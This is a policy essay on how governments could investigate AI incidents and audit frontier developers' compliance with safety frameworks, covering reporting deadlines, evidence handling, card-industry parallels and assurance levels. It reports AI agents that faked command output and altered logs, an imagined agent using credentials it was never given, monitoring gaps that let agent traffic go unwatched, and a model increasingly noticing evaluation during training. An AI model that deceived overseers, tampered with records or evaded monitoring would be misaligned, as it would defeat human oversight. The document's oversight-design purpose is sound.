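Ortega, of Apollo Research, bases the reporting deadline on those in other dangerous fields. US nuclear plants have one to 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment, and airlines must report an accident immediately. The FRONTIER Act would give AI developers 72 hours. Visa's data breach rules, *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), allow three calendar days.

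When these clocks start can matter more than how long they run. Visa's clock starts when a company has evidence for a reasonable suspicion. The FRONTIER Act's starts only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer's lawyers could delay it by spending a week deciding whether the facts are sufficient.

The 24-hour proposal has some gaps, most of which Ortega acknowledges. It rewards developers for making as few claims as possible, since a claim left out of the case cannot be weakened. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The proposal also doesn't define how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If a developer claims that its monitor catches 99% of break-in attempts, one missed attempt is consistent with that claim,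 and the developer could reasonably say that nothing needs reporting.

The proposal also covers only systems that developers have released to the public. That excludes the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and would exclude the maintenance agent if it ran on an internal model. Ortega notes that developers could write cases for internal use as well, and a roster would need them to do so. Finally, the time limit for reporting runs from discovery, but the proposal leaves open how thoroughly a developer must look for incidents, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report.

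Other people should therefore be able to report too. The storage company might notice the break-in first, or an employee might want to report it after managers decide not to. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not enforce them. Contributors could withhold their names from everyone except the hub's staff, who could follow up credible reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Because developers would not have to report to it, the hub would work better alongside a compulsory deadline than in place of one.

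### Which events should count

If a government waited for serious harm before investigating, it would bring investigators in only after the accident they might have helped to prevent. The imaginary break-in and the Hugging Face attack would both fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Waiting would, however, produce few false alarms and little dispute about whether an investigation was worthwhile.

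Other industries also report near misses. Ortega gives the example of a nuclear plant operator that told its regulator in 2024 that the plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours. Nothing suggested a meltdown was about to happen. Airlines must report an in-flight fire even if everyone lands safely.

These rules work because they name specific faults. Definitions for AI tend to be vaguer. Croxton and colleagues would use those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which count an event as a serious hazard if it "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. Ortega objects that the staff on duty may not know whether an event meets that definition. For example, they may learn that someone is about to use their model to strengthen an attack on a water plant's computers, but have nobody on call who understands water plants.

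A threshold based on unauthorised behaviour by a model avoids this kind of forecasting. An engineer can check the developer's records in an afternoon to see whether the agent used a password nobody had given it. But too many incidents would meet this threshold, because agents often stray in trivial ways, such as opening a file outside their project folder. It would also miss cases in which a model does what a criminal asks. In Ortega's worked example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff of an electricity grid, and the model never disobeys its user.

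None of the three is enough alone. A government could combine them in a published list of named events that a developer must always report:

- an agent gets out of its isolated environment, or uses credentials nobody gave it
- an agent or a person disables or evades the monitoring
- someone copies a model's weights without permission
- a user gets past the safeguards and obtains serious help with a cyber attack or a weapon
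- someone dies or suffers serious injury, or major damage occurs, and a model played a part

The storage break-in meets the first item whether or not anyone is harmed. A list like this would need frequent updating. It would also generate many reports, so the government would need a separate, higher threshold for sending investigators.

### From report to call-out

An official in the office that runs the roster would decide how serious the case is by asking how far the agent got, whether it or its copies could still be active, whether other developers have the same weakness, and whether this developer can explain what happened. Ortega lets the agency choose the cases and offers no criteria for choosing them.

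An AI office could let a developer investigate a minor incident itself, with a listed organisation checking the work, and keep call-outs for serious cases. This would reduce the load on a roster that might be able to staff only one to three cases at a time. Visa's rules make a similar distinction. For a serious breach, Visa can make a company hire an investigator from an approved list. For other breaches, it can ask for an "independent investigation" by any suitably qualified firm that has not recently worked for the company. If the company fails to contain the breach within 60 business days, Visa may require an investigator from the list.

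The decision can stall if the official waits for facts that only an investigation could supply. Officials may also be reluctant to antagonise a company whose models their own government uses. A two-day limit on the decision would help, especially if the call-out went ahead automatically when the official had not decided by then. An official who declined to investigate would have to give written reasons.

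In Ortega's worked example, the developer phones the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency promptly warns the grid. But the agency does not start investigating the cause until 20 days after the report, when it has contained the threat. OpenAI admitted outsiders faster than that in 2026. Ortega also sets aside whether a government agency would have the technical skill for the analysis. A roster could help with both problems, because a listed organisation could start gathering evidence while officials were still dealing with the emergency.

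Once the official decides to investigate, the office picks an organisation, checks it for conflicts of interest and issues the call-out. The most likely cause of delay is that every suitable organisation is busy or has recently worked for the developer.

### Preserving the evidence

The developer's duty to preserve evidence should start when it first suspects an incident, before any official has decided how serious it is. Visa strongly recommends that companies disconnect a compromised computer from the network but leave it switched on, because restarting it can destroy evidence in memory. Staff should not log in to it or change its passwords. They should ask outside hosting companies to keep their logs. They should also record each step they take to contain the breach, including who took it and when.

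An AI developer could follow much the same advice by stopping the agent from acting, preserving its files, permissions and working state, and turning off automatic deletion. The investigators would need five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Run transcripts** | What the agent read, wrote and did, and its written reasoning | The agent may have falsified parts, and its written reasoning may not reveal why it acted |
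| **System logs** | Logins, network connections and times | Computers overwrite old logs, and an agent with enough access can edit them |
| **Model versions** | Which model, instructions, tools and settings the agent was using | The developer may have replaced or deleted them |
| **Training records** | Whether training rewarded similar behaviour | They are enormous, and developers guard them as trade secrets |
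| **Staff accounts** | Who approved the agent's permissions, and why nobody acted on an alert | Memories fade, and staff may fear a lawsuit |

Investigators have to check these sources against one another. In the Hugging Face case, Greenblatt reported in August 2026 that the METR and Redwood team had found more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of their set, in which agents had deliberately faked the output of a command. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have caused a pause, but the result came back instantly. The fakes the team saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but not the records that the transcripts came from. A more careful agent might have left a convincing transcript, and investigators could then have detected the fake only from a log the agent could not reach.

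#### Keeping the exact model

The developer must also keep the exact model available, because investigators can learn a lot by rerunning it under slightly different conditions. In the storage case, they could remove the old password file, or add an explicit instruction not to use other people's credentials, and see whether the agent still broke in. Ortega's imagined investigators similarly vary the attacker's inputs until they know which parts got past the safeguards.

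The developer should seal a copy of the model's weights, instructions and tools as they were at the time of the incident, because the same weights can behave differently with other instructions or tools. A later version of the model is not an adequate substitute, since further training may have removed or hidden the behaviour. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the product's name does not reliably identify the version involved.

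Models also behave differently from run to run. If an agent breaks in on 2% of attempts, investigators would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and many more to tell whether a change had made it rarer. They would need a secure place with no internet access and enough computing power to repeat the task hundreds of times. If the incident involved hundreds of agents working together, a faithful rerun might be too expensive, and the investigators would have to test only parts of it.

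### The card industry's investigators

The payment-card industry has long used investigation firms that are approved before a breach happens. When a shop or payment processor may have leaked card data, a card network such as Visa can require it to hire a forensic investigator from a list kept by the PCI Security Standards Council, the industry's standards body. Each network used to have its own list. A single list replaced them on 1 March 2011, according to the council's *PCI Forensic Investigator FAQ*. If US states each set up an AI roster, they might eventually want to combine them in the same way.

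The Council approves the investigators but takes no part in their cases. Visa decides whether a case needs an investigator. If it does, Visa sends the company a formal notice, and the company has five business days to sign a contract with a listed firm. Mastercard allows 72 hours, according to *Data protection* by the payment company Solidgate. Visa expects a preliminary report within five business days of the contract and a final one within ten business days of the investigation's end, but neither deadline limits how long the investigation can take.

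The card networks do this through their rules, without a statute. The banks that connect businesses to Visa must make their customers comply, and few shops can afford to stop taking cards. A government's contracts to buy AI models would give it less leverage, because a frontier developer depends much less on any single customer than a shop depends on Visa.

#### Separation from ordinary assessors

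Listed investigators must also be qualified assessor companies, which carry out the industry's routine security checks. This gives them relevant knowledge, but a firm could end up investigating a breach at a company whose security it had recently approved. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) therefore barred a firm from investigating any company it had assessed in the previous three years. Visa's current rule also excludes firms that have advised the company, monitored its security or carried out an earlier forensic investigation for it in that time.

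The PCI Security Standards Council confirmed in 2017 that a company may keep an investigator on retainer in case of a breach, as long as the arrangement meets the independence rules. An AI developer could likewise agree terms with several listed organisations in advance.

A three-year bar would be much harder to apply to an AI roster. ERMProtect, one of the approved card investigators, says there are 22 worldwide, so a company can usually find one with no recent ties to it. Visa's rule would stop METR, Apollo Research and Transluce from investigating OpenAI until three years after their current assessments end. Until the roster is large enough for a stricter rule, a government could instead exclude the people who did the earlier work and any organisation whose findings the incident calls into question.

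#### Control of the investigation

A company investigated under the payment card industry's rules has much less control over the inquiry than OpenAI had in 2026. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program Guide* (2021) requires a contract in which the company agrees not to direct or control the inquiry in any way. The investigator decides the scope and follows the evidence beyond the systems that hold card data if necessary, though the card networks can change the scope. The company cannot approve or change the findings.

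The investigator sends its reports to the company, its bank and the affected card networks. The networks can also ask for drafts, working papers and a table of changes between versions. The company can still dispute a draft, but the networks can see what the investigator changed afterwards. An AI roster could adopt this rule almost word for word.

#### Weaknesses of the card scheme

The breached company negotiates and pays the investigator's fee, while the card networks score the investigator's work, so investigators have reasons to please both. The networks also have money at stake, because after a breach they can charge the banks involved, which pass the cost on to the company. The retailer Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to recover about $13 million in such charges. Target, another retailer, was breached that same year and had one team investigate for the card networks and another work confidentially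 for its lawyers. An AI developer facing lawsuits would probably do the same, and its best engineers might spend their time on the private inquiry.

The Council has also loosened its independence rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program* describes the new requirements as "more flexible" and attributes most of the changes to feedback from the investigators. The Council did add one safeguard, which is that investigators must now declare any conflict of interest in every report. An AI roster would face a similar risk, because a small profession that helps to write its own rules may well ask for easier ones.

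Card investigations are also simpler in that the company has usually been the victim of an outside criminal, and the investigator looks for stolen card data using standard templates. An AI developer built the agent and chose its permissions, so an investigation is more likely to find fault with the developer's own decisions, and the developer would have stronger reasons to resist it.

### The UK's list of incident-response firms

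The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves firms that help organisations after a cyber attack. It recommends that every UK organisation use one of these firms, as CREST's *NCSC CIR Standard Level* explains, but the victim decides whether to call one. The victim also sets the scope of the work and may change it partway through, according to the NCSC's *CIR Standard Level*. A similar list for AI incidents would help a developer find a competent investigator quickly, but it would not make an unwilling developer accept an investigation.

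But the scheme's two levels are worth copying. Enhanced firms handle significant, tailor-made attacks on bodies such as central government and critical infrastructure, while Standard firms handle common attacks, often by criminals seeking money. The NCSC announced the Standard level in August 2023, with experience requirements that more firms could meet. An AI roster could let newer organisations handle minor incidents and reserve its few strongest teams for cases like the Hugging Face attack.

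### Terms of reference and fieldwork

The office that issues a call-out should also write the terms of reference, which set out the questions the investigators must answer. Most of these questions could be standard: what happened and why, which safeguards failed, whether the same thing could happen at other developers, and whether the planned fixes deal with the cause. The developer could comment on the terms but not veto them. If it had a veto, the office might spend weeks negotiating and end up with limits like those OpenAI set in 2026.

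In the storage case, the investigators would first list every agent with the same instructions and permissions, since others might have done the same thing unnoticed. They would compare the agent's transcript with the storage company's login records, which the agent probably could not alter. Then they would interview the engineers who had given it access to the old files, and search the training records for tasks that rewarded agents for finding passwords.

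Investigators would also have to handle the evidence carefully enough for another team to repeat their work. The card industry's guide requires a record of everyone who collects or handles a piece of evidence, and when. The record includes identifying details such as a file's hash, a short computed code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators work on copies, write down any failed attempt to get evidence, and keep the evidence for at least a year after the final report.

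Fieldwork is most likely to stall when the developer refuses to share evidence, for instance by saying that training records would reveal trade secrets. Someone in the roster office should hear both sides and decide within a couple of days, perhaps allowing the investigators to read the records on the developer's premises without taking copies. If the developer still refused, only a court could settle the dispute, and the investigators would meanwhile continue with the other evidence.

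### Checking the AI tools that read the records

Investigators of a large incident will need AI tools to read the transcripts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows assessors to use AI to analyse data and review documents, but the lead assessor makes the critical judgments and is responsible for the report. An investigation of an AI incident needs a stricter rule, because the tool may be a model that took part in the incident, as in the Hugging Face case, or a model closely related to one that did.

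People should check the tool's findings against the original transcripts. If they check 60 findings chosen at random and all are correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the findings are wrong. This check does not measure how much the tool missed. To estimate that, investigators could also read a sample of transcripts that the tool marked as harmless, or plant staged break-ins among the real transcripts and count how many it finds.

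A second model, from a different developer, should read the same material. If each model misses 10% of the important events and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will be missed by both. Their mistakes are probably partly related, since developers train on much of the same text, so the figure would be between 1% and 10%. People could start by checking where the two models disagree.

The card industry's guide recommends examining evidence only on computers with no internet access, which makes it hard to use the best AI models because they usually run on their developers' servers. Sending one developer's transcripts to a competitor's service would also alarm any company. Investigators could instead run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, though it might be less capable, or persuade a developer to install a stronger one in a secure facility. They should arrange this before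 an incident.

### From interim facts to repairs

Other developers may be running agents with the same weakness, so they shouldn't have to wait for the final report. Payment card investigators send the card networks samples of any malicious software they identify. In the storage case, the investigators could warn other developers within a week that agents were searching old files for passwords. An interim report must separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects, since the first batch of evidence may be badly incomplete. Investigators might hesitate to publish anything they could later have to correct, but a fixed deadline would make early, partial reports normal.

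The developer would then see a draft, so that it could correct factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. It might be tempted to send hundreds of comments and ask for more time, so it should have a limit of perhaps ten working days to respond, after which the investigators would finish the report. If they could not establish the cause, they should explain why, as card investigators must.

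Visa can reject an inadequate report and make the company pay for a new investigation by a different firm. A government with this power might use it to replace a report it found embarrassing, so it should be able to reject a report only for flaws in the investigation's methods, and should have to publish its reasons.

Recommendations can take years to have any effect. Ortega describes how a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led the regulator to start a research programme and, in 1980, to issue new fire safety rules. A five-year delay would be very long in AI. Ortega would let the agency order every relevant developer to make the recommended changes, including developers that had not yet had an incident. Without this power, the government would have to rely on publicity. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan,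 and then report on its progress.

Someone also has to test the repairs, just as card investigators must confirm that a company's corrective measures are in place and working. In the storage case, the investigators could leave a fake password in an old file, give the agent a similar task, and see whether it used the password and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

### The same case with and without a roster

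The table traces the imaginary break-in with and without a roster, assuming in both cases that the developer cooperates. Without a roster, the first two delays are taken from the Hugging Face investigation, but the 16 days there ran from the last meaningful attack, while the table counts them from discovery. Durations marked "assumed" are guesses.

| Stage | With a roster | Without a roster |
|---|---|---|
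| **Staff discover the break-in** | 1 March | 1 March |
| **Developer freezes its records** | 1 March (a legal duty) | When it chooses |
| **Government hears of it** | 2 March (24-hour limit) | Only if another law requires a report |
| **Decision to investigate** | 4 March (2 days, assumed) | The developer decides |
| **Call-out and terms of reference** | 5 March (1 day, assumed) | The two sides negotiate until 17 March |
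| **Team starts work** | 8 March (3 days, assumed) | 17 March (16 days, from the Hugging Face case) |
| **Interim facts** | 15 March (5 working days, from the card industry) | None |
| **Evidence nearly complete** | 18 March (10 days after the team starts, assumed) | 3 April (17 days, from the Hugging Face case) |
| **Fieldwork ends** | 15 April (4 weeks, assumed) | 1 May (4 weeks, assumed) |
| **Draft** | 29 April (10 working days, assumed) | 14 May (10 working days, assumed) |
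| **Final report** | 13 May (10 working days, assumed) | 28 May (10 working days, assumed) |
| **Developer responds** | 27 May (14 days, from the FRONTIER Act) | When it chooses |
| **Investigators test the repairs** | 13 August (3 months, assumed) | Only if the developer invites them |

If the developer cooperates, the roster brings the final report forward by only about two weeks. Other developers would benefit more from the interim warning on 15 March, which could reach them more than ten weeks before the final report in the other version.

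The early freeze on records could matter even more. If the developer's computers overwrite login records after 14 days (also an assumption), the records from 25 February would disappear on 11 March. With a roster, the developer would have saved them ten days earlier. Without one, unless someone at the company had thought to save them, they would be permanently lost six days before the outside team arrived.

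If the developer challenged the call-out in court and delayed the team by three weeks, the roster's final report would appear on 3 June, six days after the report from a voluntary investigation. But a developer willing to go to court would probably never have invited investigators in, so without a roster there would probably be no report.

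## How compliance with a safety framework would be checked

A government could also ask a listed organisation to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, even when there has been no incident. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised by May 2025 to commission such reviews, and an Illinois law requires a yearly audit. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no practical guidance on how to carry out a review, so they wrote some in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

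A company that volunteers for a review can decide who does it, what evidence the reviewer sees and when it happens. Under a roster, the government would make most of those decisions, but the reviewer's work would be much the same.

### From a promise to an opinion

The assessor first has to establish which version of the framework applies, because developers revise their frameworks and one year's releases may fall under two or three versions. The fairest rule is to judge each decision by the version in force on the day the developer made it, and to list every change since the last assessment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company logs its changes and gives reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from an unjustified weakening.

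Next, the assessor turns each promise into something testable. The method that takes the least work is to grade the framework's sentences as written. Readers can easily follow the results, but two assessors might well give different grades on the same evidence.

A control framework costs more but gives clearer answers. It lists the outcome that each promise requires and the controls, meaning specific policies or procedures, that should produce it. The assessor can then answer yes or no for each control. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that a safety case stays accurate after the model's release, and the controls include naming two members of staff to oversee the safety case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and meeting after each release.

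Homewood and colleagues expect the developer or a firm it hires to write the controls before the review. The developer could then choose controls that it already meets, so under a roster a government office should approve them. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-level maturity scale, as the US government does for some software projects. They think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, because only one of the five levels marks the threshold for compliance.

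The assessor then gathers evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort by how close it comes to the actual work. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model before its staff use it:

- **Structural evidence**, such as an organisation chart, shows who is responsible for the test.
- **Procedural evidence**, such as internal guidance and approval emails, shows what steps staff should follow and whether someone signed them off.
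- **Operational evidence**, such as interviews and watching people work, can reveal that staff skip the test when a deadline is close.
- **Technical evidence**, such as system logs, shows whether the test ran before anyone first used the model.

Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to provide and expose few secrets, but they show only how a company intends to govern itself. Logs and direct tests provide much stronger evidence of whether it follows its framework, but they require specialist skill and computing power, and they increase the damage a leak could do.

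Assessors cannot check every decision, so they test a sample. Suppose the developer put 40 model versions into internal use in a year and skipped the promised test for four of them. An assessor who checked ten versions at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 20 would raise the chance to 95%.

Random samples are much worse at finding rare gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic unmonitored. Yet the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. If 0.1% of sessions go unmonitored, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including even one. An assessor should therefore also choose cases by risk, starting with the agents with the widest access.

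An assessor can grade compliance as pass or fail, or add a middle category for partial compliance. Homewood and colleagues mention a third, rarely used scale, on which the assessor states how confident they are that the company complied. A report could usefully give both the grade and the confidence, with a separate category for promises that nobody could assess. Combining the results into one percentage would be a mistake, because holding 39 meetings on time does not make up for releasing one model without its safeguards.

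As in an incident investigation, the developer should see a draft and correct factual errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer also be allowed to supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, with its objections recorded. For example, an approval that seems to be missing may be in a filing system the assessor never saw. The paper suggests arbitration for disputes that the normal review cannot settle.

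Finally, the assessor gives an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state what the auditor examined, what the auditor left out and why, how much confidence the work supports, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to infer that the withheld evidence would have counted against the company. They cite financial auditing standards in support, but those standards are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not assume that the accounts are false. The milder rule would probably be enough for a roster if the government treated a missing opinion as a reason to send an assessor back.

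### Testing one promise

OpenAI promised in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues in September 2026). An assessor would have to decide which models this covers, what makes a third party available, and when testing is feasible.

If OpenAI released a new model on 1 June, the assessor would ask the company for its correspondence with evaluators, the contracts, the records of who had access to the model, and the launch schedule. The assessor would also contact the evaluators directly, because OpenAI's files might not include an evaluator's offer that someone ignored. The table gives three hypothetical sets of facts.

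| Finding | What the evidence shows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | Two evaluators had access from 20 April, chose their own tests and delivered results on 20 May. Access records and the evaluators both confirm this. | Outsiders were available and tested the model independently before its release. |
| **Breach** | Two qualified evaluators offered in April to start at once. A manager turned them down in an email because the results might be embarrassing. No outsider tested the model. | Evaluators were available, and nobody recorded a practical obstacle. |
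| **No answer** | OpenAI asked one evaluator on 10 May. The evaluator needed until 7 June, and OpenAI released the model without the test. | OpenAI never specified whether it must ask earlier, ask anyone else, or delay a release by six days. |

OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that there was a breach at all. The company did not write "all models", so they could reply that it works with third parties on many other models.

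When an assessor can't tell whether a company complied, it can at least explain what is missing. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, which state what the company will do if a named condition arises. For example, OpenAI could promise to approach at least three evaluators eight weeks before releasing any model above a named capability threshold, and to record the reason if none of them tests it. An assessor could check most of that from dated emails.

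But an assessor who applied this stricter rule before OpenAI adopted it would find the company in breach of a promise it had not made. The same problem can arise with any control framework, because the controls are usually more specific than the original text. A report should therefore list failed controls separately from broken promises.

The equivalent clauses at other developers are weaker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", and Google DeepMind also uses external evaluations "as appropriate". An evaluator can confirm whether it was available in April, but the developer decides what is appropriate. Unless the developer wrote down a test for making that decision, an assessor could find almost nothing that would prove a breach.

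### What a thorough check costs

Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition and let companies mix them. The table leaves out their options for publishing the results.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| **Evidence** | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
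| **Criteria** | The framework's own wording | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| **After a failure** | No delay to the company's plans | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for a wider set of key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would be of little use to a government. Accountants reading board minutes could confirm that a company has a safety committee, but not whether a promised test took place. The authors accept that structural evidence gives only limited assurance, and offer this version partly as a manageable first attempt for companies.

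The comprehensive version requires managers' and engineers' time as well as the reviewers' fees. It also gives outsiders access to more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Private interviews and whistleblower protection could reassure staff who fear retaliation, but would do less for those worried about lawsuits.

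Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly for managing risk, reviewing compliance and handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. They rate evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly for AI expertise but low for compliance reviews, because these organisations had never done one. These are judgments from May 2025, but they make a good case for joint teams, in which an accounting firm would test controls and document the results while an evaluator assessed whether those controls made sense for an AI agent.

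### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can report "found no breach" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lower levels, but assumes at the top level that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
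|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of a model through an external interface, some internal documents, key staff | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2, moderate** (months) | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, computing and decision records, staff across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
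| **AAL-3, high** (several years) | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, anything else the auditor asks to examine | The company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4, very high** (continuous) | Tamper-evident records, the computing hardware, facilities at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

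The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that might do these audits, which is another reason for caution.

In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they were unsure of both dates.

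The work of late 2026 is hard to place on this scale. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo is assessing four agreed claims, while an AAL-2 auditor would also look at the company's practices more broadly. The scale combines depth and breadth, yet an evaluator can see as much of one monitoring system as an employee does and nothing of how executives decide on a release. A listed organisation should probably state a level for each question it answers, because a single level for the whole company could overstate how thorough the weakest part of the work was.

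For checking compliance, the important difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but would miss a company that keeps good documents and ignores them. In the OpenAI example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept a signed statement that no evaluator was available in April, while an AAL-2 auditor would look for the email in which the manager turned down two evaluators. A government that wants to know whether a developer keeps its promises should ask for at least AAL-2. Assessing six developers every year, at $1 million each, would cost about $6 million a year.

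An auditor can assess part of a company accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer controls its main public model well but miss an internal version with much wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The assessor should start from a full list of the developer's models and check it against computing records if the developer will provide them.

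### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessment is one way to get the access that AAL-2 requires. Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle beforehand, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Their recommendation |
|---|---|
| **What do evaluators examine?** | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
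| **How do they gather information?** | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| **How long do they stay?** | Continuously, with shorter reviews only as a stopgap |
| **When do they look more closely?** | After serious incidents or major changes |
| **What terms apply?** | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
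| **What do they publish?** | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| **Who hears serious concerns?** | A named safety executive, then the board |

The developer would grant requests for further information by default and explain any refusal. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI controlled the data.

The three areas in the first row concern a developer's internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues chose them because recent incidents had exposed weaknesses there and because outsiders can do little with only a model's public interface.

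Evaluators have tested monitoring more than any other area. They check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how often they miss harmful behaviour, and whether a warning reaches a person in time. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting disguised the source of an agent's traffic, so the monitoring system ignored it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours, left subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) unmonitored. An assessor who only read documents would have learned that Anthropic had a monitoring system, but probably not that it had either flaw.

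To check the limits on agents, evaluators would examine the sandboxes (isolated environments) that agents run in and the permissions and passwords the agents hold. They could also instruct a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox and see whether anyone noticed. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. Developers may be reluctant because the details would help an attacker.

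To assess alignment, evaluators would test both the finished model and versions the developer saves during training. A model can show worrying behaviour halfway through training and then stop, possibly because it has learned to hide its reasoning. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Tests on the finished model alone would not show when such a change began or what caused it.

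### Continuous or yearly

Charnock and colleagues argue for a continuous presence of evaluators because developers keep changing their models, monitors and agents' permissions, so findings go out of date quickly. Evaluators who stay can follow up a new concern at once and check whether a repair still works three months later. They also don't have to negotiate again and relearn the systems each time. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

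Staff also know when to expect a yearly review, and Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees follow the rules more carefully around that date. They still recommend yearly reviews, even in their comprehensive version, because they doubt that more frequent ones would justify the extra cost.

The two recommendations mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. How a board makes safety decisions may change little in a year, whereas an engineer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for settings that change all the time. Each audit opinion would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse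 or drop to a lower level if these changed significantly.

Continuous work would occupy a large share of a small roster's staff. Placing three people at each of six developers would take 18 of the 57 qualified staff in the illustrative roster of four organisations, or nearly a third. Those 18 would also be unable to investigate incidents at the developers where they had worked. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the evaluator's office review the findings, in case the embedded team grows too close to the developer.

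A government could reasonably begin with yearly compliance assessments, add a review whenever a developer makes a major change, and reserve continuous assessment teams for the developers whose internal agents have the most freedom. A yearly assessment would have done little to catch the flaws METR found at Anthropic if an engineer had introduced them the week after the assessors left.

### When the promises are weak

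A developer can pass a compliance check by following a weak framework or by rewriting a promise it expects to break. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure their risk against their competitors' behaviour, so the whole industry could lower its standards without anyone breaching a framework. They conclude that current frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account.

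Defenders of compliance checks can reply that published findings expose weak rules. Stelling and colleagues think public assessment may push companies to improve, because their reputation affects whom they can hire and how regulators treat them. Public assessment can also show that a stronger promise is practical if a competitor has already made it. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

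Anyone can criticise a published safety framework, but an assessor with inside access can also report how the developer has used the discretion it allows. Suppose a developer promises outside testing "as appropriate", and the assessor reports that the developer considered testing appropriate for none of its last six releases. The developer would not have breached its framework, but customers and legislators would learn how little the promise commits it to.

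A more serious weakness of the reply is that compliance checks can reward vagueness. A developer that promises to test every model eight weeks before release will eventually miss a date, and could be fined for it in California, while a competitor that promises to test "where feasible" may never receive a bad report. If the government counts only breaches, the first developer has a good reason to make its own promises vaguer.

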